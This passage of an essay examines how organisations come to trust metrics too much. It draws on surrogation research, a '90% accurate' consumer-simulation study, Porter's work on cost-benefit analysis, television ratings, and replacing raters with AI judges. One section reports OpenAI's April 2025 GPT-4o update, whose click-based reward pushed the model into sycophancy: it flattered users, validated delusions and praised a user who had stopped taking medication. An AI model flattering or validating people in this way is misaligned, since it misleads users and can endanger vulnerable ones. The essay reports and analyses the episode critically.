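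The dashboard's designer then combines the measure with others. Suppose "quality" is 50 percent user preference, 30 percent correctness and 20 percent safety. The old version scores 50 on preference, since it would tie with itself, 90 on correctness and 95 on safety, for a total of 71. The new one scores 58, 88 and 95, for a total of 74.4. The quality score rises by 3.4 points, and someone who sees only the total can't tell that correctness went down.

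By the following spring the engineer has changed teams, and a new product manager has inherited a goal of raising quality to 78. The manager has no particular reason to ask where the number came from, because it has a plain name and a history on a chart, and everyone already uses it in their plans.

### Why the people who use a number doubt it less

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposes that uncertainty about a technology is high among the people who produce the knowledge about it. It falls to its lowest point, the trough, among people who are committed to the technology and use the knowledge without producing it. It rises again among outsiders who distrust the institution or favor a rival technology. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most.

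MacKenzie's main case is the guidance of American nuclear missiles, which he had covered in his 1990 history *Inventing Accuracy*. A missile's accuracy is usually measured by the radius of the circle in which half the warheads should land. Nobody could test this on the wartime route, north over the Arctic to the Soviet Union, so engineers relied on models to extend the results of test flights from California to a Pacific atoll. People who had worked on the guidance systems knew how many assumptions went into the estimate, but those who managed the programs or planned around the missiles were more inclined to treat it as a fact.

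Barry Goldwater was one of the doubters on the far side of the trough. He made the missiles' supposed accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post about MacKenzie's work. He was also an Air Force Reserve general who favored bombers. There were real technical grounds for doubt, but a critic promoting a rival weapon would probably have found some anyway, so outsiders' doubts are not good evidence that a number is wrong.

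MacKenzie presents the trough as a schematic figure based on case studies, not a plot of measured confidence, and writes that several pieces of research suggest the pattern. The best-known attempt to apply it elsewhere only partly supports it. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who spent years among climate modelers, argued in 2005 that the producers of a model aren't always its best critics. Some modelers were attached to their models or had trouble keeping a critical distance, and atmospheric scientists who worked with observations could be better placed to see the faults. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, because modelers use components that other people built.

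Lahsen's objection applies to AI companies too. The team that fits a reward model produces the scores but uses labels that a vendor's raters made under somebody else's guidelines. It may know all about the scores' errors and still trust the labels too much. Nobody seems to have measured how people's confidence in a reward model varies with their distance from it, though a survey inside one company could do this fairly easily.

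### Treating the measure as the goal

Uncertainty absorption concerns what information reaches people, but restoring the missing caveats wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. People who know that a measure is imperfect may still act as if it were the thing it measures, which accounting researchers call *surrogation*. For example, a manager whose goal is satisfied customers surrogates by making decisions as though the survey score were satisfaction itself.

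The term comes from *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012), which reports two experiments on how pay affects this tendency. People surrogated most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less when it depended on several measures of the same goal. The paper proposes that people replace a hard question, such as whether service has improved, with an easier one, such as whether the score went up. Having several measures that don't quite agree presumably makes it harder to mistake any one of them for the goal.

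Choi and colleagues found that the tendency persisted after they removed the incentive to maximize the measure, and also when they changed the incentive so that maximizing it cost participants money. Self-interest, the obvious alternative to confusion as an explanation, doesn't account for either result.

A related experiment provides weaker evidence on this point. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways to cut costs, all within the acceptable range for safety, but the options that saved more also lowered water quality more. Half received a fixed payment of 100,000 units of an experimental currency, worth $5, and half received 20 percent of the plant's savings. On a scale where higher numbers mean more surrogation, the average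 choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a difference of about one standard deviation. Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid and the other half that it was flexible, which made no significant difference (6.03 against 5.58). But the bonus directly rewarded the choices that counted as surrogation, so someone who understood the risk to the water and wanted the money would have made the same choice as someone who had forgotten about the water.

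A second study, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), tested whether taking part in setting a strategy reduces surrogation. People who chose the strategy surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no detectable effect, which surprised the researchers. If this carries over to AI companies, explaining a metric's history to new staff may help less than one would hope, since they would be hearing about a choice that other people made. But the experiment was about business strategy, so applying it to AI companies is very speculative.

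Other researchers have found more conditions that matter:

- Black, Meservy, Tayler and Williams reported in 2021 that simply giving people a measure can be enough to cause surrogation, without any pay attached to it. Putting a score on a dashboard might therefore have some effect on its own.
- Jeremiah Bentley found in 2019 that people surrogated less when they could explain their decisions in writing.
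- *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports an experiment on decisions about product innovation. A more flexible measurement system reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and the investments had opportunity costs.
- In the brain-imaging experiment *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, longer response times and greater brain activity went with less surrogation. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that people surrogate when they don't stop to think.

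This list makes the body of research look larger than it is. Several of the studies share an author, Tayler, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2012 experiments, successful or failed. Most of the findings come from short, artificial tasks. They make it plausible that a product team would come to treat a reward model's score as user satisfaction, especially if its bonuses depended on that one score, but they don't show how often this happens or how long it takes.

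### How 90 percent of a correlation became 90 percent accuracy

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, October 2025) shows how quickly a figure can lose its meaning outside the group that calculated it. The study tested whether language models could stand in for the shoppers who rate ideas for new products. The researchers, from Colgate-Palmolive and the statistical consultancy PyMC Labs, had 57 past surveys with 9,300 American participants in all. Each participant had looked at a slide about one hypothetical personal care product and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it.

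For every human participant, the researchers prompted a language model with that person's characteristics, such as age and income, and showed it the same slide. When they asked for a number, the model nearly always gave a 3, while most people had given a 4 or a 5. So they let the model answer in words instead. To convert each answer into a rating, they wrote a reference statement for each point on the scale and used another program to measure how similar in meaning the answer was to each one.

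Suppose the five similarities for an answer such as "I'd probably buy it" are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. Dividing each by their total gives the five ratings probabilities of 0, 7, 20, 40 and 33 percent, and an average rating of 4.0. This spreads the answer over several ratings, which is reasonable because people would also disagree about whether it means a 4 or a 5.

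The researchers then calculated the correlation between the model's average rating for each product and the human average. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of averages rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The human averages were all close to 4.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so some of the differences between products were probably chance, and even a second survey of real people wouldn't have reproduced them exactly.

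To estimate how closely a second survey would match the first, the researchers randomly split each survey's participants into two halves 2,000 times and correlated the halves' averages across the 57 products. Then they divided the correlation between the model and people by the correlation between the halves. The result for GPT-4o was 90 percent, which the paper's abstract describes as "90% of human test–retest reliability". In an ordinary test-retest study the same people answer twice, but nobody did so here, and the paper explains that the retest is simulated.

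The ratio doesn't say how often the model is right. Suppose the two human halves correlate at 0.64. (This number is invented, to show the arithmetic.) The model's correlation with one half is then 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576. Each half is itself a noisy estimate of what shoppers in general would say, and correcting for that noise gives the model a correlation of 0.576/√0.64 = 0.72 with the true averages. If the averages follow a bell curve, the chance that the model correctly picks the more popular of two products is

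1/2 + arcsin(0.72)/π = 76 percent.

Guessing would be right half the time. A real survey of half a panel, typically about 80 people, would be right 80 percent of the time under the same assumptions. So the model would be nearly as good as a small survey at ranking products, which is impressive for a method that needs no survey data for training. But a ratio of 90 percent never means 90 percent correct choices, because the formula would give only 86 percent even if the two halves of the panel agreed perfectly.

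People who retold the study in public shortened the figure to "90% accurate". Because the study is about purchase intent, this sounds like nine correct predictions out of ten about what people buy. Participants only said whether they would buy products that didn't exist yet, so the study contains no purchases. Maier and colleagues note that people tend to be too positive in such surveys, and that simulated consumers can't fully capture how budgets, culture and marketing affect real purchases.

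It also helps to know what other methods scored.

| Method | Model | Share of the human correlation | Similarity of the spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | GPT-4o | about 80% | 0.26 |
| Ask for words, have the model convert them | GPT-4o | 85% | 0.72 |
| Ask for words, compare with reference statements | GPT-4o | 90% | 0.88 |
| Ask for words, compare with reference statements | Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 90% | 0.80 |
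| The same, without the person's characteristics | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 0.91 |

The last column is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative shares of human and model ratings. For example, if 30 percent of people and 42 percent of simulated people gave a rating of 3 or lower, and this was the largest gap, the similarity would be 0.88.

A model that answered 3 almost every time still reached 80 percent on the headline measure because its occasional 2s and 4s went to roughly the right products, which makes 90 percent look less remarkable. In the final row, the model was given no personal characteristics and reproduced the spread of human ratings very well, but it was much worse at identifying which products people preferred. Either measure alone could make a poor simulation look good, and the public version of the result included only one.

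The paper's abstract already leaves out some of its qualifications. It gives the similarity of the ratings as above 0.85, which was true of GPT-4o but not of Gemini. It also doesn't mention that the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these same 57 surveys, so nobody knows how well the statements would work on others. The discussion section acknowledges this. It also warns that the simulated consumers didn't consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity, and that the method probably worked because the models' training data contain so much talk about such products. The paper calls the method "not a wholesale replacement for human research" and suggests that companies screen ideas with simulated consumers and save human panels for the most promising ones.

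None of this makes the study bad, since an abstract has room for only about 150 words and the limits are in the discussion section, where a careful reader would find them. But an executive who hears "90% accurate" in a meeting has probably not read that section. Companies that sell simulated customers have an obvious interest in quoting the figure without the limits.

### Which qualifications have to survive

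Large organizations couldn't function without this kind of simplification. If a dashboard has 40 measures with five caveats each, an executive would have to read 200 caveats before making a decision. March and Simon treated uncertainty absorption as a normal part of how organizations coordinate. It lets departments plan around one number instead of each judging the evidence again and reaching a different answer. The specialist is also often the best person to weigh the doubts, and an engineer who forwards all of them to an executive may be leaving that judgment to someone less able to make it.

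Some executives encourage surrogation on purpose. Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 executives and mid-level managers and found that executives designed dashboards so that the managers below them would treat the measures as the strategy. Managers who believed the measures matched the strategy also reported better performance, although this depended on the quality of the dashboard. The study relied on managers' perceptions of performance, so it is weak evidence that the practice works. Still, it is easy to see why a company would want all its call center supervisors to share the same idea of customer satisfaction.

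A reasonable test for keeping a qualification is whether knowing it might change someone's decision. In the chatbot example, the launch memo can safely omit the 4-point margin of error, because the new version is ahead at both ends of the range, but not the judge's possible bias towards short answers, which could mean that most people prefer the old version. In practice, people often keep the margin of error, because it is easy to calculate and looks rigorous, and leave out the judge's bias, because nobody has a number for it.

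Which qualifications matter also depends on the decision. If Colgate-Palmolive wants to choose which 10 of 50 toothpaste ideas to show to a human panel, it needs only a rough ranking, so it hardly matters that the model's ratings are more spread out than people's. If it wants to forecast sales, it has to know that the study measured stated intentions. A manager planning a launch in one region needs the warning about regional differences, and a company that makes an unfamiliar kind of product needs the warning about training data. A summary that served all of them would have to be nearly as long as the study's discussion section.

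An engineer who reports a score can leave out what doesn't matter for today's launch, but can't know that another team will use the same score next year to set bonuses or compare vendors. The details don't all have to accompany the number, but documentation rules should ensure that the next user can find them. A good name also helps. "AI-judge win rate" is only slightly longer than "user preference", and a new product manager who reads it at least knows that no users were involved.

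## How a score gains the power to decide

A manager can overrule a score, but managers often follow it even when experienced colleagues have doubts, and accuracy is only one of the reasons. Officials adopt numbers partly because other people don't trust their judgment. Rivals accept a common number, even a flawed one, because it lets them reach a deal. And when managers believe everyone is using a model successfully, they may stop valuing what their staff know without it.

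The evidence for these explanations comes from American water projects, television ratings and the sales department of a telecom company. One well-documented case comes from an AI company. OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts and withdrew it within days.

### Numbers as a defense against distrust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that professionals and officials turn to explicit rules of calculation mostly when others don't trust them. His examples range from British actuaries and accountants to French and American engineers. In Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, an interviewer suggested to Porter that in each case the people who claimed to be objective gained power. *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) contrasts these groups with professions that the public defers to, such as structural engineers, who use calculations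 but ultimately rely on their own judgment. Porter attributes the spread of more rigorous methods in the twentieth century to distrust rather than to better results.

One of Porter's main cases is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which plans dams, canals and flood defenses. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority early in the twentieth century, so it had little need for standard methods. Around 1940, utility companies and railroads began to attack the figures. An engineer who followed a fixed rule for adding up the savings to shippers and the costs of construction could say that any competent engineer would have reached the same answer, rather than having to defend a personal judgment against a railroad's experts. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political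 Problem*, adds that engineers were practicing this kind of analysis before economists joined them.

The rules left plenty of room for judgment, since somebody still had to decide which benefits to count. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how the Army Corps of Engineers had to keep its reputation for scientific impartiality while respecting the customs of Congress, and how the limits of its calculations showed when a group as powerful as the railroads objected.

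A launch meeting at an AI company creates a similar incentive. If the manager of the long-winded chatbot approves the briefer version and customers hate it, the manager can point to the 58 percent win rate. If the manager delays the release because a colleague finds the answers curt, the only justification is that colleague's opinion. Approving the release is therefore safer for the manager, even if the colleague is usually right and the win rate is nearly worthless.

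Distrust of personal judgment is sometimes deserved. An official who chooses projects can favor friends, and a product manager can mistake their own taste for what users want. A fixed procedure makes such favoritism and mistakes harder to hide.

### A number that opponents can agree on

The price of advertising time on a television network depends on how many people will watch. The network gains from a high estimate and the advertiser from a low one, so neither trusts the other's figure, and both use an outside company's ratings.

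In *Audience Economics* (2003), the media scholar Philip Napoli distinguishes the predicted, measured and actual audiences. Suppose an advertiser pays $20 per thousand viewers for a predicted audience of 10 million, or $200,000. If the ratings company later reports 9 million, the network owes the advertiser about $20,000 worth of extra advertising time. It owes the same amount even if 10 million people actually watched, because the contract depends on the measured audience and nobody can observe the actual one.

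Ien Ang's *Desperately Seeking the Audience* (1991) goes further and argues that the "television audience" of the ratings is largely an institutional invention. People at home half-watch while they talk or iron, and for many reasons, but ratings reduce this to whether someone counted as a viewer. The count can also change when viewers' habits don't. In 1987 the ratings company Nielsen moved its national American service to "people meters", on which household members press buttons to show that they are watching. The big networks' ratings fell, and the networks disputed the new method.

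So a number can keep its authority for years without being very accurate, as long as both sides accept it. But there are limits. After congressional hearings in 1963 exposed poor practices at ratings companies, the American industry set up a council to audit them. Advertisers and networks both have money at stake, so each has a reason to complain about errors that favor the other. Viewers have no part in the agreement, so errors that hurt only viewers can last much longer.

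Teams inside a company also want different things. A product team may want to launch an update that a research team wants to keep working on, and an A/B test lets them settle the matter without either persuading the other. Pachidi and Huysman (2018), in *Organizational intelligence in the digital age*, describe this as one of the attractions of analytics, since employees can treat its results as objective information that bridges their viewpoints. A junior employee whom managers would otherwise ignore can also get a hearing by bringing figures. But Pachidi and Huysman warn that people tend to treat a finished model as objective, although its builder made many subjective choices. Their chapter is a theoretical argument, with an invented telecom company as its example.

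Employees who have figures get a hearing more easily, while those who have only experience may find it harder to be heard than before. Pachidi and Huysman add that if staff have to act on the model's output alone, they also stop learning from direct experience, so their own judgment may eventually become less worth listening to.

### The account managers who pretended to use the predictions

In some companies, a model gains authority before anyone has shown that it works. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) follows the introduction of predictive algorithms in the sales department of a large telecom company. It uses the term *regime of knowing* for an organization's understanding of what is worth knowing, how people should find it out, and who has authority to decide such questions.

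The department's 100 account managers sold to other businesses and had long relied on personal contact. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), a summary of the two-year study, mentions frequent lunches, trips to sporting events and keeping up with customers' family lives. The company then brought in data scientists, who didn't know how selling worked, to predict customers' needs from large amounts of past data.

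The account managers disliked the change but didn't openly refuse. They said they were using the predictions to find sales opportunities but mostly carried on as before, which the researchers call *symbolic conformity*. The data scientists responded by hiding how little the account managers used the predictions and telling management that the new approach was a great success (*symbolic advocacy*). Each side's pretense made the other's more convincing. Management thought the department had adopted the algorithms and was doing well with them, so it put them fully into practice. Eventually the company no longer needed the account managers, and they lost their jobs.

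*Playing the Numbers Game* (Pachidi, Huysman and Berends, 2016), an earlier paper apparently from the same long study, gives a better idea of how far the department's records could differ from what its staff knew. It draws on 77 interviews and 21 observations over 24 months. Account managers had to record sales opportunities in a shared customer database, which forecast revenue by multiplying each opportunity's value by a percentage that depended on its stage, such as 40 percent for a "lead". One account manager described entering a lead worth a million as 100,000 to avoid attention from the rest of the company, which reduced its contribution to the forecast from 400,000 to 40,000. The company also expected a lead for every product line with every customer, so account managers sometimes entered a fake one worth a single euro. Many kept the real information in private spreadsheets.

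Any model fitted to such a database would partly reflect these maneuvers. The account managers had created some of that problem themselves, for understandable reasons. They had also given management no visible sign that they disagreed with the predictions.

The study covers one department in one company, and its explanation rests on the researchers' interpretation of interviews and observations. It doesn't show that the algorithms sold less than the account managers would have. More usefully, it found that management made a radical change without real evidence that the new way of knowing customers was better than the old one. Managers took use of the model as a sign of its quality, but much of that use was pretend.

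The same thing could easily happen with an AI judge. Suppose a company requires its product reviewers to consult the judge before approving an answer. The reviewers don't trust it, so they read the answers themselves and tick a box saying they consulted it. The company's records then show that reviewers use the judge for every decision. A note such as "I ignored the judge because it misread the question" would have been much better evidence, though it would have caused more trouble.

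### The update OpenAI released and withdrew

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since the previous May. For each update, engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them and evaluate the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

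One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or excessive flattery and agreement.

Giving more weight to a thumbs signal can change which answer scores higher, even if nobody changes the main signal. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 10 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.54. At 40 percent, the honest answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.66. The flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, and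 training can then make the model strongly favor flattery even if the difference in score is small.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that it was too easy to overoptimize. Lambert also reports the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users who ask about their own business idea have a stake in whether it is brilliant, while a paid rater has none. Users also know their own situation, which paid raters don't, but they may reward an answer for pleasing them.

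The exact cause is still somewhat uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that an OpenAI model designer also blamed the update's original system message, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
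|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff's impressions from talking to the model | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Included no specific test for sycophancy |
| Small A/B tests | Clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

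OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the launch process.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. Engineers made many versions of the update, and the handful with the highest intelligence and safety results went into A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of one version, later known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for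 ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users with over-the-top language.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of what some testers felt. The company launched the update, citing the positive signals from users in the A/B test. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day.

Complaints about absurd flattery came quickly. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law cites a user who reported that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. The model praised the user for speaking the truth so clearly. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In its May 2 account,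 OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and said the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measures.

OpenAI returned to a version called GG. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

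### What each side had to prove

OpenAI held the testers' warning to a higher standard than the metrics in this decision. It took the good A/B result as a reason to launch, and its account doesn't mention anyone asking beforehand whether the test could detect a model that flattered people. Afterwards it concluded that the test lacked the right signals. The testers had to show why an impression should outweigh a measurement. A poor score on a sycophancy test would have helped them, but the launch process had no such test, which made their warning easier to dismiss.

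OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It could equally have asked whether to launch a new personality for 500 million weekly users when the main evidence about how it treated people was clicks from an A/B test that may have lasted a few days (its length isn't public). The evidence would have been the same, but the people who trusted the metrics would have had to defend them.

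Lambert thinks this way of weighing evidence comes naturally to AI researchers, whose core skill is improving results on good benchmarks. A release decision may draw on hundreds of measurements, which makes it easy to assume they cover everything important.

Usage figures also took time to gain this much influence. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking how often people used it was controversial when the company began doing so in early 2023. Some colleagues couldn't see why it mattered, because they had judged earlier products by whether the technology was impressive. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure. In the telecom study's terms, OpenAI's regime of knowing had changed, though for a more sensible reason, since a few researchers' impressions are weak evidence of what hundreds of millions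 of people need.

Porter's explanation may also apply, since anyone who approved the launch could point to the A/B result afterwards. The lesson from television may apply too, because the result gave teams with different priorities something to agree on. These are guesses, as no record of the launch discussion is public.

### Users' approval was one of the misleading signals

The episode was more than a case of models overruling people, because users gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that went into training and chose HH over the alternatives in the A/B test. The testers were a small group of employees, not typical of ChatGPT's users, and they disagreed with what a much larger group of customers seemed to want. If OpenAI had held the update back, critics could have accused it of putting its staff's taste ahead of its users' preferences.

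Part of the problem was that a click recorded only a user's reaction to one answer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person may enjoy each compliment and only later realize that none of them meant anything.

Averages also hide rare but serious harm. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, if an A/B test gave the new version to 10,000 people, about seven of them would show such signs. If all seven stopped using ChatGPT because the new version made them worse, the return rate would fall by 0.07 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

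People whom a chatbot harms might keep using it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a monthlong study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more. But an A/B test that counts frequent returns as success would count these users among its best results, whether or not ChatGPT was harming them.

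### The case for launching

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing and that some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. If so, the people deciding had to weigh good scores against a vague feeling. Lambert points out that models often feel odd during AI development and that it can be very hard to identify why. Programmers also complained about strange behavior in Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and many found it worse than its predecessor, but its problems were minor compared with GPT-4o's. Lambert suggests that the withdrawn version of GPT-4o might even have been a better assistant for most tasks.

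A company that acted on every such feeling would block many good updates. Suppose testers examine 20 updates, two of which are seriously flawed. They are uneasy about both, but also about six of the 18 good ones, so only a quarter of their warnings are correct. Blocking all eight would prevent two bad releases but also six good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad release does more than three times as much harm as a good release does good.

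Nobody can do this calculation for OpenAI without knowing how often its testers had been uneasy before, what happened next, and how well the metrics had performed in the past. GG had already reached users with a milder form of the same fault, which suggests that good results in OpenAI's process were not strong evidence against sycophancy. The company also had options between launching the update and abandoning it, such as spending another week finding out what the testers had noticed.

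Accounts differ on how vague their doubts were. According to three employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, and the article places this before the launch decision. That fits poorly with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged the problem in testing. Perhaps the discussion happened outside the formal tests, or the channel was created later than the article's order of events suggests. If the team did name sycophancy before the launch, the defense that its doubts were vague is much weaker. OpenAI would have had a specific warning about a behavior that its own rules discouraged, and only a measurement of it would have been missing.

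Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. Lambert disagrees, partly because people who train model behavior at the leading companies say they don't consider user engagement at all. But the return rate mattered to OpenAI's product team, and HH did well on it. The people who chose between versions could therefore have rewarded engagement even if those who trained the model had no interest in it.

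### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI's account of May 2 included several commitments that would change who has to prove what. It promised to:

- treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and when A/B results look good;
- give expert testing more weight in the final decision;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests;
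- in some cases, let volunteers try a version and comment on it before release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first of these would have directly affected the April decision, since it allows an unquantified concern to stop an update that scores well. It is also the hardest to check. Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification of them. The company also had not disclosed which internal benchmarks an update must pass. Georgetown Law's open questions included who had approved the April release and what score would have been bad enough to prevent it.

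There is better evidence about the models that followed. OpenAI did build a test for sycophancy, and included the results in its published safety report for GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the organization Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI's later method of replaying real conversations through a candidate model also fits the promise of better offline evaluations.

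OpenAI also soon let users choose among personalities such as "candid" and "quirky", as it had promised in its first statement. This may reduce the harm from forcing one personality on everyone, but it lets people who enjoy flattery choose more of it.

GPT-5 may have improved because OpenAI had a sycophancy score to optimize, rather than because it gave its testers more say. If so, testers could still have little say over the next problem that has no score. Commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Turley told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The May commitments didn't rule out such a goal, but it favors a future version like HH, which people return to every day, before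 any tester has tried it.

The clearest sign that OpenAI had kept its most important promise would be an update with good metrics that it stopped because testers were uneasy. Outsiders would probably never hear about it, since companies seldom announce what they decide not to release.

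## How paid raters are replaced by models trained on their work

OpenAI's expert testers had little influence on the April launch, but they still worked there and could object. Paid raters may lose even the chance to object, because a model that imitates their past judgments can do most of their work for much less money.

The best evidence on how models replace paid raters comes from search engines, whose developers have compared model labels with human ones in detail since 2023. The evidence from AI companies is more limited and consists mostly of cost estimates, published training methods and news reports about layoffs.

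### How fifty raters become three

Suppose the chatbot company employs 50 raters who each compare 200 pairs of answers a day, for a total of 10,000 pairs. The team fits a model to their past choices, or writes instructions for an AI judge, and tests it on pairs the raters have already labeled. The model agrees with a rater about 75 percent of the time, as often as two raters agree with each other. The team decides the model is as good as another rater and gives it all 10,000 pairs. A second model labels the same pairs, and people look only at the 5 percent where the two models disagree. Three raters can handle those 500 pairs. One or two others may stay to write instructions for the models, and the company no longer needs the rest.

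The model may agree with raters as often as they agree with each other and still be a poor substitute for a group of them. If each rater is right 85 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, two raters agree on about 75 percent of pairs, and a majority of three is right 94 percent of the time. A model that is right 85 percent of the time agrees with a rater just as often, but if it makes the same mistakes every time, the majority of three of its answers is still right only 85 percent of the time.

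Sending only the disagreements to people has a similar weakness. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared human and model grades for graduate students' English essays and found that the models nearly always agreed with each other more than with people. If both the company's models overrate confident answers, they will agree on those pairs, and the three remaining raters will never see them.

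### What a label costs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that an AI-generated preference label cost about $0.06 at the time, compared with $0.67 for a human one. For the chatbot company's 10,000 daily comparisons, that is $600 a day instead of $6,700. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeling, so the real ratio depends a lot on the task.

Another comparison comes from search research, where a model labeled data for far less than human assessors did. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual test of search systems run by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, assessors read the documents that competing systems find and label the relevant ones. In one early round, they spent more than 700 hours on 86,000 documents at a cost of about $15,000, according to *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance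 Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023). That is about 17 cents and half a minute per document. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), a study of systems that match images with text, OpenAI's o3 model labeled 6,554 pairs for about $6, or less than a tenth of a cent each. The tasks differ, but the gap is so large that the model would still be cheaper after almost any correction for this.

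### Training feedback from written principles

AI companies began replacing part of the human feedback used in training before they had good evidence about cost. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes Anthropic's method for training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The developers wrote a short list of principles, and a language model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. They then trained the reward model on these choices instead of human comparisons for harm, though people still compared answers for helpfulness. One aim was to save time when the objective changed, since the developers could edit the principles instead of collecting new labels.

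Replacing raters with an AI judge that follows written principles gives the few people who write the principles much of the influence that many raters used to have, and the judge gets the rest. Suppose 60 of 100 raters think a frank answer about drug doses is acceptable and 40 think it is harmful. A reward model fitted to their choices learns a small score gap of 0.405. An AI judge might make the same choice 98 times out of 100. If the team records only the judge's choices, the training data loses almost all of the disagreement among people, and the gap grows to 3.89.

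The general name for the approach is *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. Some early studies, especially those that tested only chat, found that it could replace human data completely. Lambert concludes that it has not replaced human data in practice, and suggests that small projects start with AI feedback and expect to add human feedback as they grow.

Training methods published in 2025 and 2026 range from Amazon's, which uses no new human labels, to Anthropic's, which still includes comparisons by crowd workers. Companies rarely publish how much of each kind of feedback they use.

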